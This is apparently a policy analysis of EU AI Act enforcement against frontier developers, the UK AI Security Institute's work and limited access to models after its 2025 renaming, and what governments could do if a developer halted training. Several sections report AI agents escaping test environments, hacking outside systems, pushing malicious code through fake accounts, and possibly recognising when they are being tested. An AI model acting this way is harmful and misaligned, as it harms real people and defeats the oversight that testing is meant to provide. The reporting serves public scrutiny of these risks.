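Providers of models with systemic risk have had four main duties since August 2025. They must evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents to the AI Office, and protect the model and the computers that hold it from theft or attack. Models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists the dangers officials have in mind: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, threats to fundamental rights, and loss of control. EU law therefore obliges companies to guard against loss of control, which the Paris and Delhi declarations did not mention.

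The Act leaves much of the detail to a code of practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign has to show by other means that it obeys the law. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed, according to Tech Policy Press. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

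In the safety chapter, companies promise to decide in advance how much risk is acceptable and to measure each model against that limit. They agree to go on developing, selling or using a model only if they judge its risks acceptable, and otherwise to reduce the risks or hold the model back. Google and Mistral have therefore both accepted, as they did in Seoul in 2024, that they should sometimes stop, but now a regulator can ask how they reached their judgement. The companies still set the limits themselves, so they have plenty of room to conclude that a profitable model is safe enough.

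The Omnibus changed little in this part of the Act, but it removed the Commission's power to make the code binding on every company in the EU. EU lawmakers explained that a code with such limited legal effect did not need formal approval. If the Commission had kept the power, it could have held Meta to the code's terms, though the underlying duties bind Meta either way.

### Enforcement since August 2026

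For the first year, AI Office staff checked compliance mainly by talking to companies. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls these talks the preferred first step and says they will continue. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has also had enforcement powers, which Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes officials using in sequence. They first demand documents, then evaluate the model itself if the documents are not enough. The Commission can then require a company to reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

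The first test came immediately, when an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment in July and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Days later Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through Parliament, complained that the EU had learned about the OpenAI incident from a company blog. Commission officials told Reuters that both companies had informed them before going public, but on either account the regulator depended on what the companies chose to tell it.

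The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for providers of models with systemic risk, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In September Regnier told reporters that the Commission could, in extreme cases, "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) says this was the first time the Commission had publicly linked a recall to particular incidents. On 9 October the Commission called a special meeting of its scientific panel of 60 independent experts to discuss models that had escaped control.

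Later that month Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the companies that had received requests. Both had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient. Its staff asked about security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. In November they asked how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected and what the companies had changed since, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. They also asked about reports that new frontier models were becoming harder to monitor. Formal cases could open in December, Stanciuc (2026) reported on the 6th in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. The Commission had not yet fined a developer or recalled a model under these rules.

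The companies have a serious legal defence. The Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model reaches the market, and some lawyers argue that this covers both incidents because they happened during tests. If they are right, the Commission has little authority over the stage at which a dangerous model first exists. But Article 55 of the Act requires providers to address systemic risks that may stem from a model's development, which suggests that development is not wholly exempt. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presents the cases as a test of how far the Act reaches. The answer would also affect a developer that stopped during training.

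The AI Office has a small staff for this work. In *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, Stan (2026) counted 36 staff in the unit that evaluates models. Agence Europe reported earlier that year that 40 of the office's 140 employees worked on AI safety. The Omnibus requires the EU to give the office adequate resources, subject to the normal budget process, so the number of inspectors will depend on later spending decisions.

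### Did Europe retreat from safety?

In November 2025, 127 civil society organisations condemned the Commission's wider package of digital reforms, which also covered data protection, as the "biggest rollback of digital fundamental rights in EU history". In a joint opinion in January 2026, the EU's data protection authorities accepted the need to simplify, but opposed the Commission's plan to end public registration for systems whose makers had exempted them by deciding that they were not high-risk. Without registration, nobody outside the company would have known about the exemption.

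Parliament and the member states kept the registration duty in a simpler form. They also restored a strict limit on using sensitive personal data to detect bias, as Cooley notes. The critics therefore won some of what they wanted, but not on the dates. Someone rejected by a biased hiring system in early 2027 can rely on discrimination and data protection law, but the system's maker will not yet have had to meet the AI Act's rules on testing and documentation.

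Defenders of the Omnibus reply that rules without standards or working regulators would have produced paperwork and little protection. That is a good argument for waiting until the standards are ready, roughly as the Commission originally proposed, but a weaker one for fixed dates that apply even if the standards arrive early. Lawmakers say in the preamble that they have not reduced the level of protection, which is hard to accept given how many systems can now go on sale before the rules begin.

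The EU retreated on the everyday harms that AI systems cause, which are as much a part of safety as loss of control is. It did not retreat in law on frontier models. The companies that wanted the Act delayed also asked for a delay to the rules for these models, but the EU did not delay them.

Mistral has to obey the same frontier rules as American companies, but nobody will know whether the Commission enforces them even-handedly until Mistral has an accident too. The first publicly known investigations concern two American firms, and Fortune (2026) describes the growth of the AI Office as part of the EU's "tech sovereignty" strategy. A cynic would say that the rules survived because they mainly burden American companies, but the incidents at those two firms would have embarrassed any regulator into acting.

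Others worry more about enforcement than about the Act's text. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, three campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers urged EU leaders to use all the Act's powers, including fines and removal from the market. They pointed out that the strictest duties rest on what companies declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results. This reliance on self-reporting seems to be the weak point of the European system, because without independent checks a regulator could not confirm that a developer had stopped training a model.

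Companies are at least changing their products. More than 180 organisations signed a separate code on labelling AI-generated content, and *Europe's AI Act gets real* (Axios, 2026) reports that Anthropic will add an invisible watermark to text from future Claude models to comply with the Act.

### A training run that stops early

Suppose that a developer with other models on sale in the EU starts training a new one with 400 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network. It plans to use 15 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A common estimate is that training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, roughly two to make a prediction and four to correct the network afterwards. The whole run would therefore need

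6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations,

or 3.6 times the threshold for systemic risk. If the run lasts 100 days at a steady pace, it will cross the threshold on day 28.

On day 20, a fifth of the way through, the developer's safety team finds something alarming and the company stops. It has used 7.2 × 10^24 operations, which is still below the threshold.

However, the developer already has a duty to notify the Commission. A company must do so within two weeks of learning that a model will pass 10^25 operations. The developer could calculate the total once it had settled the model's size and the amount of data. Even if it settled them only on the first day, its notice was due by day 15.

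| Duty | Position on day 20 |
|---|---|
| Notify the Commission of a model expected to have systemic risk | Already due |
| Assess and reduce systemic risks, secure the model, report serious incidents | Disputed, because the model is unreleased and below the threshold |
| Document the model, adopt a copyright policy for it, summarise its training data | Does not arise unless the company releases the unfinished model |
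| Rules for chatbots and high-risk systems built on the model | Do not arise unless someone puts such a system on the market or into use |
| Duties on the developer's older models | Continue as before |

The disputed row depends partly on the argument over research and testing. Under the Commission's guidelines, a model's life begins with its main training run, which suggests that the developer should have been managing the risks from the first day. A lawyer for the developer would answer that a model below the threshold that nobody can buy is still research. If the developer had signed the code, it would also have promised to manage risks during development.

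Whether the developer plans to resume also matters, because a developer that abandons the model for good no longer expects to cross the threshold and could reasonably ask the AI Office to close the file. If it is only pausing, it may still expect to cross. The operations already used count towards the total, so after a restart the model would reach 10^25 with another 2.8 × 10^24 operations, or about eight more days of training. If the company had instead stopped a third of the way through, at 1.2 × 10^25, the presumption of systemic risk would already apply.

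If the company released the unfinished model to recover some of its costs, it would owe the ordinary duties on general-purpose models, though the Commission could still place the model in the stricter category if it proved unusually capable. If the company released the weights under a free and open licence, as Mistral often does, it could skip some of the documentation but would still need a copyright policy and a summary of the training data. It is less clear how the Act treats a model used only inside the company. Under the Act's preamble, some purely internal uses do not count as placing a model on the market, so a developer might be able to announce a halt in releases while its own researchers go on using the model.

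The Act does not oblige the developer to continue training. Its duties concern how companies build and sell AI, and the Commission's strongest powers are to take a model off the market, so French ministers could not use the Act to make Mistral resume training. The Act also does not reward a company for stopping. The AI Office could ask what the safety team had found and whether the same problem affected models already on sale, so a developer that gave its reasons honestly might face more questions than one that blamed a chip shortage.

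## What the British institute did after its renaming

Britain has no AI Act to amend, so the AI Security Institute's work is the best record of how the government handles frontier models. Ministers renamed the institute in February 2025 and promised that its work would stay the same. Its publications and dealings with developers since then are evidence of whether they kept that promise.

### The announcement in Munich

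Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025, three days after Britain declined to sign the Paris statement. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the name was meant to reflect a focus on serious risks with security implications. Kyle's examples were chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. He created a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office, the British interior ministry. The institute would also assess frontier models with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the research arm of the Ministry of Defence.

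On the same day, Kyle announced an agreement with Anthropic, which the government's new Sovereign AI unit had negotiated. It mainly covered the use of AI in public services and scientific research.

Kyle said that the institute's work "won't change". The press release also called the announcement a "reset" and promised a "revitalised" institute, which is hard to reconcile with that assurance. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, stressed continuity, saying that the focus had been on security from the start.

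Ten days later Kyle told Parliament in a written statement that the new name better reflected "the priorities they have always focussed on" (UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025)). In a letter dated the same day to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) added that the change matched what the public expected of such a body. He had also told the institute to take a leading role in testing models from any country, whether open or closed. Kyle raised the danger from the models themselves in both the statement and the letter, but the Munich press release did not mention it.

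### Did the work change?

The AI Security Institute says it now has more than 100 technical staff, up from just over 30 technical researchers in May 2024. Its budget is harder to compare over time. Bloomberg has called the institute the world's best-funded government-backed AI body. The clearest public figure for a single programme is £27 million for the Alignment Project, which funds research on making AI systems do what people intend. That sum includes money from outside partners. The project announced its first 60 grants in February 2026.

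The AI Security Institute's blog gives a rough picture of its research. It lists 25 posts from the year before the renaming and 72 from the 20 months after it, up to 26 October 2026. The table groups them by topic, based on their titles and summaries. "Control and alignment" covers work on agents that deceive, sabotage, escape or exceed their instructions, and on ways of supervising them. "Misuse" covers hacking, biology, crime and attacks on a model's safeguards. Another reader would group a few posts differently.

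| Main subject | February 2024 to February 2025 | March 2025 to October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Control and alignment | 1 | 18 |
| Misuse | 2 | 20 |
| General evaluations, tools, partnerships and other subjects | 22 | 34 |
| Total | 25 | 72 |

The first column is a weak baseline because the institute mostly wrote about setting itself up before the renaming. The second column is more informative. Misuse does not dominate it, which suggests that the new name did not push the institute towards hackers and terrorists and away from loss of control. In 2025, the institute published seven posts on each subject after the renaming. In 2026, it published 13 on misuse and 11 on control and alignment.

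On 11 March 2025, less than a month after its renaming was announced in Munich, the institute published its approach to technical solutions for misuse and loss of control. In April it released RepliBench, a set of tests for whether a model could copy itself without help. Later that year it built a software library for experiments on controlling untrustworthy agents and tested ten methods of detecting models that deliberately underperform.

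Blog posts show only what an institute chooses to publish, and governments keep research on biological weapons quiet, so the security work could have grown much more than the number of posts suggests. Only two posts are labelled "Chem-Bio", both from 26 October 2026. But the institute does more control and alignment work than before, so Kyle's assurance holds up on the subject that matters most for a halt.

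Security was part of the institute's work before 2025. In October 2024 the AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, argued that state evaluators had a special ability to assess national security risks. It chose to evaluate models that were likely to match or beat the best then available.

Kyle ruled out two subjects for the institute, bias and freedom of speech. He told Onwurah that his department would deal with bias through its work on AI assurance (independent checks on AI products) and a scheme called the Fairness Innovation Challenge. But none of the institute's 25 earlier posts was mainly about either subject, so it gave up little of what it had been publishing. The announcement probably mattered more as a signal to people who associated AI safety with policing speech, some of whom had just come to power in Washington.

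The institute's researchers kept studying how AI affects ordinary people. They published work on whether chatbots misinform voters, how models persuade people (in *Science*), chatbot flattery and productivity at work. None of these topics clearly belongs under chemical weapons, cyberattacks or crime.

Other bodies also dropped the word "safety". The international network of such institutes, whose ten members include Britain, France, the EU and the United States, is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

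### What the testers found

In July 2026 the institute published an estimate of how far open models lag behind closed ones at hacking. A closed model is one whose developer keeps the weights private. The institute tested leading models of both kinds on cyber tasks and identified which earlier closed models had performed about as well as the newest open ones. Two recent Chinese open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched closed frontier models released four to seven months before them. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.

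This puts a rough limit on what a developer can achieve by withholding a model that is good at hacking. If the gap stays the same, anyone will be able to download a comparable model about half a year later. Withholding the model is still worthwhile because defenders could fix a lot of software in that time, but a minister worried about attackers would want to know what happens afterward. The estimate covers only cyber tasks, and the lag in other fields could be longer or shorter.

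Another experiment, from April 2026, tested how much an AI agent could learn about the people testing it. The researchers placed OpenClaw, an open-source agent, inside a sandbox, a sealed environment meant to isolate software, and tried to hide where it was. The agent still identified the institute by name, worked out who one of its human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. This was one agent on one platform, but it points to a serious problem, because a model that can tell it is being tested may behave better than it would elsewhere.

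In August 2026 the institute disclosed its most alarming result, an accident in which agents in a routine cyber evaluation took sustained action against real people and organisations. The institute had given the agents internet access so that they would have the same tools as a real attacker. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic's Mythos 5 used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer into approving malicious code. This is a supply-chain attack, which plants malicious code in software that other people rely on.

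The institute then simulated similar situations and found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models had. The institute and Anthropic agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model tested, according to XenoSpectrum, but they disagree about whether newer models behaved better because their training had improved or because they detected that they were being tested. If they detected the test, the good results are much weaker evidence of how they would behave outside it.

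These cases also weaken the distinction Kyle drew in Munich. The institute was studying a security question, how useful a model would be to a hacker, when it found a safety problem, a model that attacked people without being asked to. It called its follow-up a study of "alignment failures".

After the accident the institute stopped its highest-risk cyber tests and promised not to resume them until it had tightened internet access, begun monitoring tests in real time and reconsidered how it designed them. By 1 October it had made the changes and could restart most of its work, according to the AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). So a British public body has recently stopped dangerous AI work voluntarily, explained why and set conditions for starting again. A developer could copy the procedure but could not expect the same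 calm reception, because the institute has no shareholders and lost only some weeks of testing.

### Access that others can take away

The institute can test a closed model only if the developer provides it, and British law gives the institute no power to require this. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities through pre-deployment testing, but concludes that it can no longer take its privileged access for granted.

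The pre-release testing arrangement worked well at first, but its record for 2026 is mixed. In late 2024 the institute and its American counterpart jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. In November 2025 the institute reported on a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5.

| Model | When | What the institute received |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | April 2026 | Tested it while the public had no access |
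| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | Spring 2026 | Tested it; a published evaluation does not settle whether access came before release |
| Claude Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | Summer 2026 | Tested it, with the same doubt about timing |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 (Anthropic) | 1 September 2026 | Not submitted before release |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | Early September 2026 | Tested it in the week of its release |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic), GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna (OpenAI) | 22 September 2026 | Reportedly withheld |

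Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to the institute, the first time it had bypassed it, according to Jones (2026) in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*. The company said that only a set of American organisations could use the model for the time being and that it was working with the American government to widen access. The executive summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), its technical report on the model, names one outside tester, the American nonprofit METR. The Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister, replied only that the institute "continues to collaborate closely" with developers, including Anthropic. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that British observers feared the American government alone would end up reviewing frontier models.

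On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the institute until American officials had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. The request covered the models that the two companies had launched on 22 September, according to Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. A senior American official said the aim was to secure American systems first and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. That is hard to reconcile with the institute's test of Astra earlier in the month, unless the Americans had already finished testing it.

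The White House then reversed its decision. *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) relayed a Telegraph report of 11 October that American developers could again give Britain early access. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the newspaper reports of its start and its end. By 11 October, however, Mythos 5.1 had been in use for almost six weeks.

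An earlier interruption came in June 2026, when the American government imposed temporary export restrictions on Mythos 5 and its sister model Fable 5 that kept foreign users out, according to *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026). At a hearing on 8 July, the committee chair Liam Byrne complained to ministers that the United States had delayed British access to advanced models. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, answered that Britain should make itself hard to do without and named trust and safety among the fields in which it should build its own products (Business and Trade Committee, *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce*, 2026). Britain's skill in testing models can serve that aim only if its testers are given access to them.

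The institute therefore depends on the goodwill of the American government as well as the companies. This is true even of Google DeepMind, which is also in London and with which the institute expanded its partnership in December 2025. DeepMind's owner, Alphabet, is an American company, so the American government could make the same request about Gemini. None of the 97 posts names a Gemini model in its title or summary. Google's models may well appear in the institute's comparative studies, but its public reports on single models are about those from Anthropic, OpenAI and Chinese developers.

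A halt could leave the institute with even less to examine. Pre-deployment testing takes place when a developer plans a release, and a company that stopped halfway through training would have none planned. British officials would have to ask to see the unfinished model, and Alphabet could refuse. But it would have a good reason to agree, because if a government laboratory confirmed the danger, that would be the best answer to anyone who thought the company was making excuses.

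### The law that never came

While the institute was still called the AI Safety Institute, the government planned to have an act of Parliament define its role. Ministers told the Commons science committee that they agreed an AI law was needed. They promised to consult soon on binding rules for the companies building the most powerful models and to put the institute on a statutory footing, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*. The plan for the institute was modest, since it aimed to strengthen voluntary cooperation with developers. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* described a frontier AI bill as already being drafted.

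Ministers' answers to MPs show the plan to legislate fading. On 31 March 2025, six weeks after Munich, the junior minister Feryal Clark still spoke of a clear ambition to legislate for the most powerful systems (Parallel Parliament). When an MP asked in July whether the government would give the institute statutory powers, Clark replied that most AI systems should be regulated at the point of use (Clark 2025, *AI Security Institute*). In April 2026 an MP asked about compulsory independent assessments before anyone develops AI with dangerous offensive capabilities. Narayan repeated that most systems should be regulated at the point of use and said that the institute's role was to build up evidence about the risks (Parallel Parliament).

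The promised bill has not reached Parliament. Neither answer addressed the laboratories, and by December 2026 Jonathan Reynolds was openly arguing that a British law could cause the country to lose access to new models. September's events can also be used to argue against him, because Britain lost access for a time without having passed any law.

In September 2026 the Labour backbencher Alex Sobel proposed a bill to ban the development of superintelligent AI in Britain and make the government monitor systems that might lead to it. The campaign group ControlAI drafted the text. Backbenchers' bills seldom pass without government support.

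Burnham also closed the science department, which had created and renamed the institute and to which Kyle had assigned the work on bias. By September Narayan was working for both the Cabinet Office and a new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, as the address on the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026) shows. Narayan now attends Cabinet, so a warning about a frontier model can reach the prime minister more directly. But the government no longer has a department whose main subject is technology, and AI policy now shares a ministry with business and trade. A halt at Google DeepMind would be partly a matter for the minister responsible for industry.

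Burnham promised the United Nations on 22 September 2026 that Britain would work towards standards for developing the most capable systems securely and with suitable openness. The AI Security Institute made its first contribution in October with *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), which proposed a voluntary approach. Its staff warned that progress had outpaced several of the practices developers use to manage risk, and that dangers now appear earlier, while a model is still in development. They offered to work out better practices with the companies, and hoped that formal technical standards might follow. They were "not seeking to mandate requirements", and the institute had no legal power to do so. A standard could still help a developer that wanted to halt by giving it a published benchmark to cite, but it would not restrain a competitor that ignored the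 benchmark.

MPs wanted more than this. On 18 November, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by Byrne's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, listed ten gaps in British protection. Britain has not defined how much risk is acceptable, the institute cannot demand access to a model, and nobody has to report accidents. The government also has few controls on how companies train models or use them internally, and no power to restrict or stop a model's deployment. The committee recommended legislation, including a duty on developers to prevent harm.

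If a developer had already halted, the institute's lack of power to stop a model would not matter, but ministers would still need a definition of acceptable risk. Neither the institute nor the summits had produced one, so ministers would have to improvise, perhaps within days and while the company's share price was falling.

The committee also noted that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee action when the institute and a company disagree about a model's safety. The usual worry is that a company will go ahead despite a warning. But a developer could also be convinced that its model was dangerous when state testers had found nothing. Ministers could then cite their own experts to press the developer to resume, even if those experts had seen less of the model than the developer had.

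### Critics of the narrower remit

AI Now, an American research institute that studies the power of technology companies, criticised the renaming on the day. Khlaaf (2025), its chief AI scientist, was less concerned about the loss of work on bias than about the new partnership with the defence laboratory. Frontier models have security weaknesses, and an adversary may be able to extract sensitive training data from them. Khlaaf feared that such systems would pass superficial tests in the name of security before they were fit for military use. She proposed rigorous evaluation, kept separate from partnerships with industry.

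The British arrangements are open to that objection. Kyle announced the agreement with Anthropic alongside the name change, so the government became a partner of a company whose models it tests. Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, later took a global lobbying post at Anthropic and planned to remain chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds ambitious research. In September 2026 Onwurah called this a clear conflict of interest. Clifford's case concerns ARIA, not the institute, but it shows how small the British AI world is.

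The institute's conduct is a partial answer to Khlaaf. Its staff published damaging accounts of Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's Astra while they still needed both companies to supply models, which a captured tester would not have done. But outsiders cannot tell how many findings it has not published, and because it relies on voluntary access, it always has a reason to avoid offending the companies.

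Parliament has found the institute hard to question. In July 2026 the Business and Trade Committee asked to meet its staff and waited almost two months for a reply, which proposed a date when MPs would be away. Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, told the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, that public institutions should not treat Parliament in this way. In the Lords, a critic of the government quoted the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, as calling the government's approach to AI chronically insufficient and "increasingly out of step with public attitudes" (Parallel Parliament (2026)). The critic was objecting to ministers' reluctance to legislate, which has limited de Zoete's institute more than its change of name has.

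There is a political case for the security label. When the institute was renamed in February 2025, JD Vance had just gone to Paris and mocked worries about AI safety, and the British government was trying to present AI as a source of growth. An institute for security was easier to defend to both than an institute for safety, and its researchers could still study loss of control. The growth in staff and the balance of the research fit this account, as does the institute's letter of 29 November 2026, which warned Burnham about loss of control. It is impossible to know whether an AI Safety Institute would have fared worse.

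The new name did not protect the institute's access to models. The White House treated Europe's most security-minded testing body as a foreign organisation that could wait for access, possibly because frontier models had become a security matter. Governments share safety research fairly freely but guard weapons and intelligence. The more successfully Britain presents frontier models as a national security matter, the easier it is for the United States to give British testers access only after American ones.

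## What each government has staked and what it could do if its developer stopped

British ministers have almost no legal power over Google DeepMind and cannot order it to train a model. The French state has more influence over Mistral because it is a customer and, through its investment bank, a shareholder, and it could go further in a national emergency. The money at stake is harder to judge. Britain, France and the EU have all announced huge sums for AI, but most of the money is private, and much of what it buys would still be useful if the local developer stopped.

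### British spending and the Google DeepMind agreement

British AI spending follows the AI Opportunities Action Plan, which Matt Clifford wrote for the government in January 2025. Keir Starmer's government agreed to take forward its 50 recommendations, most of which aim to get more AI built and used in Britain. Ministers promised AI growth zones, where data centres get faster planning decisions and grid connections, starting at Culham in Oxfordshire. They also promised to expand public computing capacity for researchers twentyfold by 2030. The June 2025 spending review set aside £2 billion for the plan. Supercomputing capacity was due to increase sixfold, according to *Targeted energy bill support and simpler access to legal guidance*, a January 2026 announcement from the science department (DSIT).

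The larger sums come from companies. *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions* (Kirkwood, 2026) recounts that Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Google and CoreWeave announced £31 billion of investment, mostly for AI infrastructure, alongside the UK-US Tech Prosperity Deal in September 2025. The deal was an informal memorandum. Talks on it lapsed and restarted, and in October 2026 the two governments were still arguing over Britain's digital services tax and online safety rules.

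Official announcements make such promises sound like money already being spent. *AI to accelerate national renewal and growth*, a UK government press release from December 2025, credited the deal with helping to secure £24.25 billion of private commitments in November alone. It converted this into £816 million a day and £516,000 a minute, though £816 million a day is actually about £567,000 a minute. The companies made the commitments in November but would spend the money over years, if at all.

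The same press release announced the government's main agreement with Google DeepMind, a 36-month deal signed by Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, and Demis Hassabis. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025) gives British scientists priority access to the company's scientific tools and gives the AI Security Institute priority technical access to its frontier models. The company may also develop a version of Gemini for government departments and another based on England's national curriculum. The agreement is voluntary, has no legal force and commits neither side to spend anything. The government's counterparty is Google LLC, of Mountain View, California.

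Some of these arrangements depend on new models much more than others.

| Commitment | Terms | Likely effect of a halt at Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| AI growth zones | Faster planning and power, mostly for private builders | Small, since other companies can use the sites |
| Public supercomputers | State funding for researchers | None |
| Google's British investment | £5 billion announced for infrastructure and research | Most would probably survive, because data centres also run existing models and cloud services |
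| Automated materials laboratory | Planned for 2026, built around Gemini | Could run on existing models |
| Scientific tools | Priority access, not binding | Existing tools stay; some would stop improving |
| Gemini for departments and schools | Exploratory, not binding | Could use existing models, which would slowly date |
| Early access for the AI Security Institute | Priority access, not binding | Few or no new models to test |

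A halt would affect some of the scientific tools more than others. A company worried about losing control of general AI would have little reason to stop work on specialised models such as AlphaGenome, which analyses DNA, and WeatherNext, which forecasts the weather. AlphaEvolve, which designs algorithms, and AI co-scientist, which proposes hypotheses, are built on Gemini and would no longer benefit from better versions of it.

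A halt could even help safety research. The institute has a separate research agreement with the company. AISI's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* describes it as covering shared data, joint publications and the monitoring of models' chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers). Researchers can do this work on existing models, and a company that had stopped training would have more staff free to help.

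Ministers have signed several agreements of this kind, with mixed results. In *UK signs AI deal with ElevenLabs for public service voice AI*, Stan (2026) counted a June 2026 agreement with ElevenLabs, which makes synthetic voices, as the fifth and judged that the OpenAI agreement had produced nothing. Google does more substantial commercial business with the state. Moore (2026), in *Google Cloud announces major new UK partnerships for the agentic age*, reported that its cloud division had announced another partnership with the government that month. Civil servants could keep using these services during a halt.

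The government is also making it easier to change AI suppliers. On 2 December 2026 it awarded the first contracts in a £180 million scheme to buy technology from small British AI companies, according to the Cabinet Office's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs* (2026). Arondite, a defence company, won £3.1 million to let the armed forces swap AI models from different suppliers without replacing the systems underneath. Doubleword won £2 million to run open-weight models for the government on British computers. The two contracts come to under 3% of the scheme's budget, but they are more relevant to a halt than the billions for data centres, because a ministry that can change models quickly has less reason to be alarmed when one supplier stops improving its own.

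### French and European spending

Much of the €109 billion of private investment that Macron announced at the Paris summit was foreign. The United Arab Emirates offered between €30 billion and €50 billion for a data centre campus, and the Canadian investor Brookfield offered €20 billion. Neither pledge depended on Mistral continuing to develop models, since a data centre in France can run American ones.

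The next day Ursula von der Leyen launched InvestAI, a plan to raise €200 billion across the EU. Companies and investors were to provide €150 billion and public budgets €50 billion. The total included €20 billion for gigafactories, computing centres with about 100,000 advanced chips each, where European companies could train big models. In late July 2026 the Commission launched a €30 billion programme for seven AI computing centres, according to 观察者网's *冯德莱恩想放弃追赶中美，欧盟企业不干了* (2026), a Chinese account of Politico's reporting.

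Public bodies have a much more direct stake in Mistral itself. The company raised €3 billion in September 2026 at a valuation of more than €21 billion. Samsung led the round. One of the two co-leads was the roughly €5 billion Scaleup Europe Fund, which the Commission set up so that large European technology companies would not have to raise money abroad (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral raises €3bn at a €21bn valuation*). Luxembourg joined as a new investor, and Bpifrance, the French state investment bank, invested again.

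Mistral AI's announcement, *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier*, does not give the size of any investor's stake. But €3 billion is about 14% of €21 billion, so the public investors in this round must have bought less than that between them. Mistral promised to use the money to expand its frontier research "significantly" and to buy more computing capacity for training powerful models. If it halted, the public investors would hold shares in a company that had dropped the main purpose for which it raised the money.

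The French armed forces depend on Mistral as well. In March 2025 the Ministère des Armées announced a first agreement between the company and AMIAD, the ministry's AI agency. A three-year framework agreement followed on 16 December, according to Army Recognition's *France deploys Mistral AI across military to accelerate operational decision making*. The framework agreement also covers bodies such as the Atomic Energy Commission and the navy's hydrographic service (The Star's *France's armed forces ministry awards Mistral AI framework agreement* (2026)). Such an agreement sets the terms for later orders, so it is weak evidence of how much the ministry has bought.

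Thierry (2026), in *« Un véritable changement de paradigme »*, reported that by October 2026 the French armed forces were using Mistral's technology for tasks including drafting arms contracts, planning naval missions and running a robotics unit called Pendragon. Most of this could continue on existing models, but joint research is more exposed to a halt. Mistral AI's *Through AMIAD, the French Ministry of Defense is advancing research with Mistral* (2026) lists work on robotics, embedded systems and multimodal models, which handle images and sound as well as text. Some of that work presumably needs new training runs, though not necessarily of frontier models.

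Civilian ministries began with much smaller sums. In November 2025 the finance ministry joined a trial of a Mistral chatbot for civil servants and capped its contribution at €129,849.19, according to the Ministère de l’économie's *Convention de délégation de gestion* (2025). Macron's headline figure was about 840,000 times that amount. Universities ran a similar trial in 2026, with a wider purchasing agreement in view (Amue's *MISTRAL ESR* (2026)).

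| Sum | Purpose | Source of the money | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| €200 billion | InvestAI | €50 billion public, €150 billion private | Target |
| €109 billion | AI infrastructure in France | Private | Pledges announced in February 2025 |
| €30 billion | Seven computing centres | Commission programme | Launched in July 2026 |
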